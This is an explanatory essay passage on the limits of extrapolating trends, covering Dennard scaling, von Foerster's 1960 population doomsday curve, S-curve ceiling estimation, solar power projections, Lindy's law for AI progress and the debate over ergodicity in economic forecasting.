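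Processor clock speed stopped rising even though the technology behind it kept improving. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, and for a given design it determines how fast a single program runs. Intel's fastest new processors went from 60 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. Another decade at that pace would have taken them past 100 gigahertz, but Intel's eight-core desktop processor of 2014 ran at 3.0 to 3.5 gigahertz. It had about 2.6 billion transistors, however, compared with 125 million in 2004, so transistor counts had stayed close to Moore's law.

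The two measures had risen together because of a regularity that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. The table shows what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and raise the clock speed by the same factor.

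| Quantity | If voltage falls too | If voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ÷ k | ÷ k |
| Voltage | ÷ k | unchanged |
| Clock speed | × k | × k |
| Power per transistor | ÷ k² | unchanged |
| Transistors per unit of area | × k² | × k² |
| Heat per unit of area | unchanged | × k² |

As long as voltage fell, chips could become denser and faster without running hotter. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current at low voltages even when switched off. With a fixed voltage, doubling the number of transistors in an area while raising the clock speed as before would double the heat. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but held the clock speed down, using the extra transistors to put several processors (cores) on each chip. Extrapolating from the trends in 2004 would have predicted transistor counts well but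 badly overestimated the speed of programs that could run on only one core.

### The population curve that ended in 2026

The best-known failure of an accelerating trend involves population rather than technology. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. By their formula, the world's population would become infinite on that date.

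They started from the usual equation for growth, in which a population N grows at a rate a, so that dN/dt = a · N. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that a falls as a population becomes crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population becomes better at overcoming natural hazards. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

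dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1/k) · N, which has the solution N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, and a₀, K and k are constants. Fitting the curve to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that about 17, and the one after that about 8. Infinitely many doublings would fit in before the end of 2026. Exponential growth, by contrast, never becomes infinite, because every doubling takes equally long.

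The table compares the curve with the dates when the population passed round numbers, taken from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and with the United Nations estimate for 2024. The last column is the growth rate the curve requires, 0.99 / (2026.87 − t).

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth required by the curve |
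|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.0% a year |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.9% a year |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.5% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 | 14% a year |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% a year |

The forecast did well for about three decades and, if anything, was too low. In the 1970s and 1980s the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to International Business Times UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell behind the curve only in about 1993, according to International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction*, although Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994.

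The curve assumed that larger populations grow faster, which had stopped being true thirty years earlier. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then declined, though the population kept rising. This didn't show in the totals because in 1963 the population was already above the curve, and the curve required growth of only 1.6% a year. It didn't require more than 2.3% until about 1984. A forecaster who checked only the total would have found the forecast accurate long after its assumption had failed, but one who checked the yearly growth rate would have noticed the problem much sooner.

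Population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people, and especially fewer children, were dying. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains that the acceleration could not continue once child mortality was low. Families also chose to have fewer children, and the global birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level. Ediev thinks the curve may still have captured a real feedback effect, because larger populations produce more of the knowledge that helps people survive.

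The long record made the forecast look more reliable than it was. The estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7%, and the paper gave the date of doomsday a margin of 5.5 years. It claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the history with figures up to 2023 and found that growth of this kind began only around 1700, so most of the two thousand years of data were not evidence for the pattern.

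The data also could not have contradicted the idea of a doomsday. The equation reaches infinity on some date for any positive value of k, so the fit could determine only the date. In a retrospective described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse says that the way a model is built limits what it can find. He believes von Foerster exploited this deliberately. The predicted date was von Foerster's 115th birthday, and *Time* magazine reported in 1960 that he did not literally believe the forecast and wanted to dramatise the dangers of rapid population growth.

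Some demographers rejected the prediction at the time. *Popular Science* reports that academics wrote to *Science* calling it ridiculous, and the economic demographer Dean Spears says specialists already understood where the growth was coming from.

The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Tiroler Tageszeitung also cites, warns against the same mistake with population decline. If Japan's present rate of natural decrease, 0.77% a year, applied to the whole world for ever, the last person would disappear on 5 May 3108. He urges similar caution about AI, where rapid progress may be real and important without accelerating for ever.

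## Can the data show in advance where growth will level off?

Nothing can grow exponentially for ever, so forecasters often replace the exponential with an S-shaped curve that flattens towards a ceiling. Such curves usually fit completed growth well. They are much less useful for forecasting, because early data contain very little information about the ceiling. Forecasters have often expected growth to level off too soon.

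### The logistic curve

The most common S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, whose growth rate falls steadily as the quantity approaches its ceiling. An epidemic is the standard example. At first each patient infects several others, but later patients meet fewer and fewer people who have not already had the disease. In symbols,

dy/dt = k · (1 − y/L) · y, which has the solution y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

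Here y is the quantity, L is its ceiling, and k is its initial growth rate. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when y reaches half the ceiling and its yearly gain peaks.

While y is small compared with L, the bracket (1 − y/L) is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The exponential that matches the early part of the curve is L · e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing it by the logistic curve gives

exponential / logistic = 1 + e^(k(t − t₀)) = 1 / (1 − y/L)

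| Share of ceiling reached | Matching exponential compared with the logistic curve | Growth rate as a share of k |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% higher | 99% |
| 10% | 11% higher | 90% |
| 25% | 33% higher | 75% |
| 50% (inflection point) | 2 times as high | 50% |
| 90% | 10 times as high | 10% |

Exponential and logistic curves are almost indistinguishable at first, then separate quickly. On a logistic curve, a quantity that initially doubles every year takes only about three years to go from 10% of its ceiling to the inflection point, at half the ceiling.

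Suppose two technologies start out identically, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 11. The tenfold difference in ceilings has so far produced a gap of 10%, which is less than a typical yearly shock to the cost of solar modules. A forecaster could also attribute the gap to a slightly lower initial growth rate in the first technology.

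In principle, a forecaster could estimate the ceiling earlier from the growth rate, which falls in a straight line as y rises, by extending that line to the point where growth is zero. But the growth rate is calculated from the differences between successive measurements, and errors that are small compared with the measurements can be large compared with those differences.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

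Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data to measure how accurately the ceiling can be estimated. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, puts the confidence at 95% for much the same conditions. Both figures require data up to about the inflection point and apply only if the growth is logistic.

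More recent work agrees. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated the ceiling of a simulated logistic curve from only early and middle data, and found an extremely wide range of plausible values. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that by the time a forecaster can fit the curve with confidence, most of the development has already happened.

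Knowing more about the process, such as its growth rate, helps in estimating where growth will level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, the last of them at 27% of the ceiling. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, their estimates averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. These averages make the task look easier than it is, because individual estimates were much less certain and the researchers had assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

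Real growth may not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Before that point, even unlimited perfect measurements could not reveal the ceiling. They also simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and in how soon infected people became infectious. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged widely. New technologies may pose the same problem, because the first buyers are often enthusiasts whose behaviour may reveal little about everyone else's.

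Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, fitted curves typically put the inflection point close to the present, which on a logistic curve means a ceiling of about twice the current level. In one of their simulated epidemics, each later forecast also gave a later inflection point, until the real one arrived. They see a similar pattern in forecasts of "peak oil". In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since predicted many imminent peaks, but production has kept increasing. A paper published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections, but the true number had passed ten times that by September 2021.

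Modis, who estimates he has fitted at least 15,000 S-curves to historical data, reports the same bias towards low ceilings. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound on the ceiling, unless there is reason to think growth slows sharply while the quantity is still small.

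The forecast also depends on which quantity the forecaster plots. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. A ceiling on quarterly revenue means that the company stops growing, whereas a ceiling on cumulative revenue means that it eventually stops earning anything. It was not possible to tell from the revenue figures which of these to expect.

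### Stacked S-curves

A technology can keep improving after one of its components has levelled off, because a new component may take over. If each new component has a ceiling higher than the last by a constant factor, and the replacements arrive at regular intervals, the components' S-curves add up to roughly exponential growth.

In the example below, four generations of a technology have ceilings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each reaches its inflection point ten years after the one before. With k at 0.5, each generation initially grows by about 65% a year.

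| Year | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.6 | – |
| 20 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 6.7 | 12× |
| 30 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 68 | 10× |
| 40 | 1.0 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 610 | 9× |
| 50 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 1,104 | 1.8× |

By year 30 the second generation has almost stopped growing, but the total grows ninefold over the next ten years. A forecaster who predicted the second generation's ceiling exactly could still have badly underestimated the technology's growth.

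Growth nearly stops after year 40 because there is no fifth generation. A forecaster could hardly have predicted this from the earlier totals, since a fifth generation on the same pattern would have added less than 1% to the total in year 30. To forecast the total, the forecaster would have had to know whether engineers were developing a successor, as with the engines behind the airspeed record.

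### Solar power

The scenarios in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* have long shown the growth of solar power levelling off too early. *Creating Agent-Based Energy Transition Management Models That Can Uncover Profitable Pathways* (Hoekstra, Steinbuch and Verbong, 2017) compares editions from 2002 to 2016 with what happened. Yearly installations rose steeply, and each new edition started from the higher level but showed them staying roughly flat from then on.

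The table compares four of the agency's projections with the outcomes. The projections come from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* and *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035*, and a pv magazine column by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts.

| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
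|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 85 GW of total capacity in 2017 | 402 GW in 2017 |
| 2010 | 180 GW of total capacity in 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
| 2012 | Just over 600 GW of total capacity in 2035 | More than 3,000 GW by early 2026 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Yearly installations peak at 657 GW in 2040 | 664 GW installed in 2025 |

The last outcome comes from SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026). In October 2025, the IEA gave a lower estimate for the year, nearly 600 GW, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). By either figure, installations came close to the net-zero scenario's 2040 peak 15 years early, even though that scenario assumed far more ambitious climate policy than the others.

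The IEA replied to DW that the *Outlook* contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on governments' actual policies. This is a partial defence, because governments adopted new policies that the earlier scenarios left out. But Koomey argues in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that constant annual installations would be odd even if policy never changed. If the world had installed 100 GW a year for twenty years after 2017, total capacity would have grown about sixfold. By Wright's law, panels would then have cost roughly half as much, and the lower price would presumably have increased sales.

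Other forecasters made the same mistake. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to top out at 120–125 GW through 2024. Installations reached about 135 GW in 2020, despite the pandemic. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer found the IEA's projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so its difficulty was specific to fast-growing technologies.

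Solar growth may now be levelling off. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. SolarPower Europe forecasts that they will fall by 8% in 2026, the first contraction in over two decades according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. The main cause is an expected 24% drop in China after policy changes there, which gives some support to the IEA's view that policy drives installations.

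If yearly installations never exceed their 2025 level, total capacity has just passed its inflection point. If yearly installations start growing again in 2027, as SolarPower Europe expects, the inflection point is still to come. The figures so far fit both possibilities.

### Birth rates

The United Nations' projections of birth rates have been wrong in a similar way, according to Astral Codex Ten. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the UN repeatedly projected that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at about the same pace. A birth rate cannot fall below zero, so every decline must slow eventually. The decline may have slowed in South Korea in 2025, while rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling. The UN's forecasters could not tell from the existence of a limit how close to it the rates would get.

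Neither record can show how often forecasters predict a leveling-off too early, because Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, picked both as examples of this mistake, along with a curve that researchers fitted to METR's AI data in early 2026. Someone looking for the opposite mistake could have picked forecasts that airspeed or processor clock speed would keep rising.

### Lindy's law

A trend's age may give a rough indication of when it will end, even if the data cannot show this. In May 2026 Alexander proposed Lindy's law as a default for people who have no idea what drives AI progress. Under this law, a process will typically last about as long again as it already has.

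Alexander explains the rule with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A passer-by who knows only this should expect to wait much longer at the first, because it would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a trend of age T will last D years in total, and that an observer comes across it at a random point of its life. The share of its life that has passed, T/D, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t more years if D is less than T + t, which means that T/D is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

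1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

The chance is one half when t equals T, so the median remaining life is T. Alexander dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes T seven years in 2026. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

| Further years | Chance that a seven-year-old trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |

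This is the median time a process will last, not the "average" Alexander calls it. The mean is infinite because the formula makes very long lives likely enough. The formula also counts any lasting change in a trend as its end, including a speed-up.

The assumption that we are observing a trend at a random point in its life is doubtful for AI, because people ask how long a trend will last once it has become impressive, and few would have asked in its first years. Suppose nobody would have asked about a seven-year-old trend during its first three years. The random point then falls between the end of the third year and the end of the trend. Four years of that period have passed, so the chance that the trend ends within two more years rises to 2/(4 + 2), or 33%. Even if observers are spread evenly over a trend's life, the median forecast is too short for everyone who asks in the first half and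 too long for everyone who asks in the second.

The rule also requires that the forecaster know of no limit on how long the trend can last. Once the forecaster knows the trend's age, the formula holds only if a total life of 1 to 10 years seemed as likely beforehand as one of 10 to 100 years. That assumption is plainly false for many things. For example, the formula would give a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living to 180. Forecasters also know something about AI's limits, such as how much data centres cost and how quickly companies can build them.

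Choosing a start date is harder still. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative to 2019, which lowers the two-year chance only from 22% to 18%, but other start dates change it much more. The chance is about 3% if AI progress is seen as part of the growth in computing since Moore's prediction of 1965, and 50% if the trend is thought to have changed pace two years ago, because the rule counts from the last change.

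The rule applies to how long a trend lasts and cannot be used to guess its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues note that an S-shaped curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top. Someone who looks at a random time is therefore unlikely to find it near half its ceiling, and has no reason to expect the quantity to double and then stop.

The main objection to Lindy's law is that knowledge of what drives a trend should override a rule based only on the trend's age. Alexander agrees that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it, and he reserves the rule for cases of "true ignorance". He is addressing people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level of capability, and he thinks they should either explain their own model of AI progress or accept the rule as their starting point.

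A forecaster who understands only part of the process can still be wrong. The peak-oil forecasters knew that oil was finite, and the IEA had a detailed model of the energy system, but growth continued after both expected it to level off. A forecaster needs to know roughly where the limit lies and how fast the trend is approaching it. Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate both from the number of people who could catch a disease and how fast it spreads, though early in an outbreak of a new disease those figures are uncertain too.

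## What is an ergodic process, and does forecasting need one?

Ergodicity is a poor test of whether a process can be forecast, because some non-ergodic processes are easy to forecast and some ergodic ones are unpredictable more than a few steps ahead. Some economists nevertheless object to forecasting from past data on the grounds that the economy is non-ergodic. They argue that its past is therefore no reliable guide to its future, however long the record. This objection is more basic than the difficulty of finding a ceiling, and if it were right, it would presumably apply to technology too, since the decisions of firms, buyers and governments drive its progress.

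### Stationary and ergodic processes

Stationarity and ergodicity are properties of random processes, which are mathematical rules for producing a series of values by chance. The same rule can produce many histories, but a forecaster normally sees only one. The ensemble is the set of all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities.

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date. For every run of k values and every delay t,

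P(X₁ = a₁, …, Xₖ = aₖ) = P(X₁₊ₜ = a₁, …, Xₖ₊ₜ = aₖ)

For example, three heads in a row must be as likely on coin tosses 1,001 to 1,003 as on tosses 1 to 3.

A process is ergodic if, with probability one, the average over one infinitely long history equals the average over the ensemble of all possible histories. This must hold for anything one could average, such as the share of heads or the share of tails that come straight after a head. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) uses an equivalent definition for stationary processes, in which every event that does not depend on when the observer starts watching, such as "in the long run, 70% of tosses are heads", has a probability of either 0 or 1. Almost every history of an ergodic process therefore has the same long-run behavior.

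A stationary process need not be ergodic. Von Neumann showed that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. One of them is drawn at random and produces the whole history. If the mixture contains more than one ergodic process, the long-run averages depend on which one was drawn, so the mixture is not ergodic.

A process can also be ergodic without being stationary, as Rosser (2015) notes in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty*. Suppose a process starts in an unusual state and gradually settles down. Its probabilities change at first, but all its histories may still have the same long-run averages.

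### A known coin and a coin from a bag

Repeated tosses of a fair coin are both stationary and ergodic. Heads comes up on any given toss in half of all possible histories, and also on about half of the tosses in any one long history. In 1,000 tosses, the share of heads will fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. But even a long record of earlier tosses doesn't help predict the next one.

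Suppose a bag holds coins of every possible bias, all equally common. Someone draws one coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is stationary because the same coin produces every toss. It is not ergodic, because the average over the ensemble is 50% heads, while the average over one history is the bias of the drawn coin.

The past nevertheless predicts this coin's future well. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, give the probability that a forecaster should assign beforehand to any particular sequence of n tosses containing h heads:

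1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, h))

Here C(n, h) is the number of different orders in which h heads can occur in n tosses. To find the chance of heads on the next toss, the forecaster divides the probability of the same sequence with one more head at the end by the probability of the sequence so far. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of heads on the next toss = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

This is known as Laplace's rule. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, it gives 71/102, or 69.6%. Someone who knew that the coin's bias was 70% would do only slightly better. A forecaster who used the ensemble average instead would keep predicting 50% and be badly wrong.

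Past tosses are more useful here than with the fair coin, because they help to identify which coin came out of the bag. Shalizi and Kontorovich mention a more extreme case, a process that produces either all zeros or all ones, with equal probability. It is non-ergodic, yet a single observation is enough to predict every later value.

Al-Najjar and Shmaya proved a general version of this result. Their forecaster watches a stationary process with a finite number of possible outcomes and updates by the rules of probability. As the record grows, the forecasts become almost as good as if the forecaster had known the process's long-run frequencies from the start. The process need not be ergodic. For example, it could be an economy whose state, good or bad, the forecaster can't observe directly, with fixed but unknown chances of switching states and of showing misleading signs.

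The guarantee covers only the near future, allows for rare periods when the forecast is poor, and gives no minimum length for the record. It also requires the process to stay stationary, which is a much more serious restriction for technology forecasting.

### A bet that most players lose

The physicist Ole Peters has argued that economists too often treat averages over possible outcomes as if they described what happens to one person over time. His standard example, which *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) also uses, is a bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

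Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over a long game, a player will get heads about half the time. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, whichever comes first. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round, so a typical player loses about 5% of their wealth each round.

The table follows players who each start with a wealth of 1.

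| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of the median player | Share of players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 132 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.01% |

Both figures are correct. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that a few extremely lucky players hold almost all the wealth and pull up the average. Wealth in this bet is non-ergodic, but it can still be forecast from past results. A player who had recorded several hundred rounds would know roughly how fast wealth was shrinking and could predict that it would keep shrinking at about that rate.

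Peters's wider conclusions are controversial. The Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) describes a reply by Jason Doctor, Wakker and Wang, who dispute his claim that his approach could replace existing economics. The dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic of the bet.

### An ergodic process that soon becomes unpredictable

The logistic map is a rule with no chance in it at all. It turns each value x, between 0 and 1, into the next value:

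next x = r · x · (1 − x)

The rule resembles the equation for the logistic curve, but when r = 4 the values jump about and never settle at a ceiling. The table shows two series whose starting values differ by 0.001.

| Step | Starting at 0.200 | Starting at 0.201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.989 |

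A small error in the starting value doubles, on average, with every step. Measuring that value a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

Yet the logistic map at r = 4 is ergodic. From almost any starting value, the series spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9 and 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. A forecaster can therefore predict what share of the next million steps will fall below 0.1, but not whether step 50 will.

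### From gases to economics

*Ergodicity and the History of Neoclassical Economic Theory* (Poitras, 2013) traces the word "ergodic" to an 1884 paper by the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Physicists could measure the temperature and pressure of a gas over time, but they couldn't follow the billions of molecules responsible. They could calculate an average over all the states the molecules might be in, and the ergodic hypothesis allowed them to treat that average as equal to the average over time. Boltzmann called the hypothesis a "trick" to simplify the mathematics, according to *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics* (Kirstein, 2015). George Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved the ergodic theorems in the early 1930s.

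A physicist can repeat an experiment, but economists have only one history of the American economy from which to estimate the probabilities of everything that might have happened. Poitras argues that the ergodic hypothesis let economists apply statistical methods designed for experiments to such data. Kirstein traces the idea from the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, through the mathematician E. B. Wilson, to the influential economist Paul Samuelson.

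Samuelson used the term in a 1965 paper that became a foundation of the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that financial market prices already reflect the available information. According to Paul Davidson's *Samuelson and the Keynes/Post Keynesian Revolution*, Samuelson made a much stronger claim in 1969, that economics needs the ergodic hypothesis to be a hard science.

Davidson (1930–2024) was a leading figure among the Post Keynesians, who stress John Maynard Keynes's idea that people often have no basis for calculating the probabilities of future events. *Paul Davidson (1930-2024) and the Founding of Post Keynesian Economics* (Galbraith, Palley and Vernengo, 2024) describes the journal he founded for the school as his greatest legacy. Much of the later argument about ergodicity appeared there.

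### Davidson's argument

Davidson sets out his case in *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?* It has four steps:

1. To make a statistically reliable forecast, people would need a sample of data from the future.
2. Nobody can get one, but if a process is ergodic, data from the past will serve just as well.
3. Many important economic processes are not ergodic.
4. Past data therefore give no reliable basis for forecasting these processes.

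Davidson thinks that economies are non-ergodic mainly because people create the future by their decisions, often in ways they do not foresee. He also quotes the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1985 that much of what economists observe cannot be treated as a stationary process "without straining credulity". Keynes had made a similar complaint about Jan Tinbergen's early statistical models in 1939, arguing that the economic environment had changed during the period they covered.

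Davidson wanted to explain unemployment, not forecast technology. He argued that people who know they cannot predict the future hold on to money to keep their options open, so they spend too little for firms to employ everyone who wants to work. In his view, this gives governments a reason to intervene.

Davidson's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, because he gives a reason to think that ergodicity is enough to make past data useful, but the conclusion requires ergodicity to be necessary. The coin from the bag shows that it isn't necessary, since that process is non-ergodic and a record of past tosses still gives a reliable probability of heads on any later toss.

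A forecaster who sees only one history could not tell that the coin came from a bag. An infinitely long record of a 70% coin looks the same whether someone drew the coin at random or chose it deliberately. The first process is non-ergodic and the second is ergodic, but they differ only in histories that did not happen. Shalizi and Kontorovich make a related argument about machine learning, that the future of the history that supplied the data matters to a learner, not an average over alternatives the learner will never encounter.

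Solow's remark supports a different argument, because he was questioning whether economic processes are stationary. If their probabilities keep changing, old data may mislead. The problem is then the change itself, so a forecaster has to ask what is changing and how quickly.

### The critics and Davidson's reply

One of O'Donnell's objections in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty* (2014) is that people could never find out whether they live in an ergodic world, because the definition concerns infinitely long histories. Shalizi and Kontorovich's work adds a practical difficulty, which is that the averages of an ergodic process can converge arbitrarily slowly. Even someone who knew that a process was ergodic could not be sure that thirty years of data were enough.

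O'Donnell also accused Davidson of using two conflicting definitions and of misreading Keynes. O'Donnell argues that Keynes rejected the assumption that people have perfect knowledge, and that uncertainty comes from the limits of human abilities. Olesen (2016), who reviews the dispute in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, quotes O'Donnell's later demand that Davidson's followers show that the world is non-ergodic "and not merely assume this".

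Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts (2016), in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, compare the word "ergodic" to a shibboleth, a password that shows which group a person belongs to but means little to anyone else. They also argue that only mathematical systems can be ergodic, so a real economy cannot be. This seems too strict, because a forecaster can still ask whether an ergodic model describes an economy well, just as Farmer and Lafond asked whether a random walk describes the cost of solar modules.

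Their other objections are harder to answer. Davidson wrote that the long-run future of an ergodic world is "predetermined" and that people cannot change it. But a fair coin is ergodic, and that doesn't determine the next toss. Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts also point to chaotic systems such as the logistic map, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. They write that such a system can be "ergodic and yet uncertain". Davidson could reply that ergodicity guarantees only reliable probabilities, not exact outcomes. That would defend the narrower claim, but not his statement that the future in an ergodic world is "never uncertain".

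The critics also questioned the story about Samuelson. According to a note in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, the page Davidson cited in 2015 for Samuelson's view is the first page of someone else's article, which mentions neither Samuelson nor ergodicity. Davidson's earlier paper on Samuelson cites a different page.

In *A rejoinder to O'Donnell's critique of the ergodic/nonergodic explanation*, Davidson (2015) denied having assumed that all economic activity is non-ergodic. He meant only that people cannot calculate the odds when they make some decisions, such as major investments. He also argued that a world can be ergodic even if nobody can prove it. If O'Donnell's objection applied to every theory, Davidson wrote, astronomers could not know whether they were dealing with an ergodic system, yet they predict solar eclipses to the minute.

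The eclipse is a poor example for Davidson's purpose. Astronomers calculate eclipses from the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon and the laws of their motion. This requires the laws to stay the same and small errors in the measured positions to grow slowly, but it does not require averages over time to match averages over all the solar systems that might have existed. O'Donnell later said that he had been writing only about economics, a correction that Olesen largely accepts.

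Davidson also claimed that O'Donnell's view helps opponents of government intervention, because officials who cannot understand the economy have no reason to think they can improve it. Even if he were right about that, it would not show whether his view of uncertainty or O'Donnell's was correct.

Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts propose a better distinction, taken from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, between random events that have stable probabilities and those that have none a forecaster could estimate. They think that only the first kind can be forecast, and that economic data often belong to the second because conditions change over time. This distinction doesn't require anyone to decide whether the economy is ergodic, and it preserves Davidson's most important point, that people can change the economy in ways that nothing in its past suggests.

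### What a technology trend needs

The cost of an improving technology is neither stationary nor ergodic. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the expected logarithm of cost changes by μ · t over t years, where μ is the average yearly step, and its variance grows to K² · t, where K is the yearly volatility. Both depend on the date, so the logarithm of cost is not stationary. It is not ergodic either, because its average over a long history does not converge to a fixed value. For example, the average cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2013 is useless as a forecast for 2030.

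Each yearly change, by contrast, is just μ plus one random shock. If the shocks are independent and always have the same distribution, the changes are stationary and ergodic, and their average approaches μ as the record grows. With 33 yearly changes and K = 0.15, about the volatility of solar modules, the standard error of that average is 0.15/√33, or about 0.03. The logarithm of solar costs fell by about 0.10 a year, so the record is long enough to give a useful estimate. Rosser mentions that economic data can also become stationary when statisticians replace each value with the change from the one before.

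Peters's bet has the same structure. Each round changes the natural logarithm of the player's wealth by either 0.41 or −0.51, for an average of about −0.05. Wealth itself never stabilizes, but *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that the rate of change in its logarithm is ergodic.

As in the bet, the average and the median can differ widely in a cost forecast. If the shocks are normally distributed, the average over all possible future costs is e^(variance/2) times the median, because a few very expensive outcomes pull it up. In the earlier solar example with ten past changes, the variance at a lead time of twenty years was 1.35, so the average is nearly twice the median. Two forecasters using the same data and model could therefore publish figures that differ by nearly a factor of two if one reported the average and the other the median.

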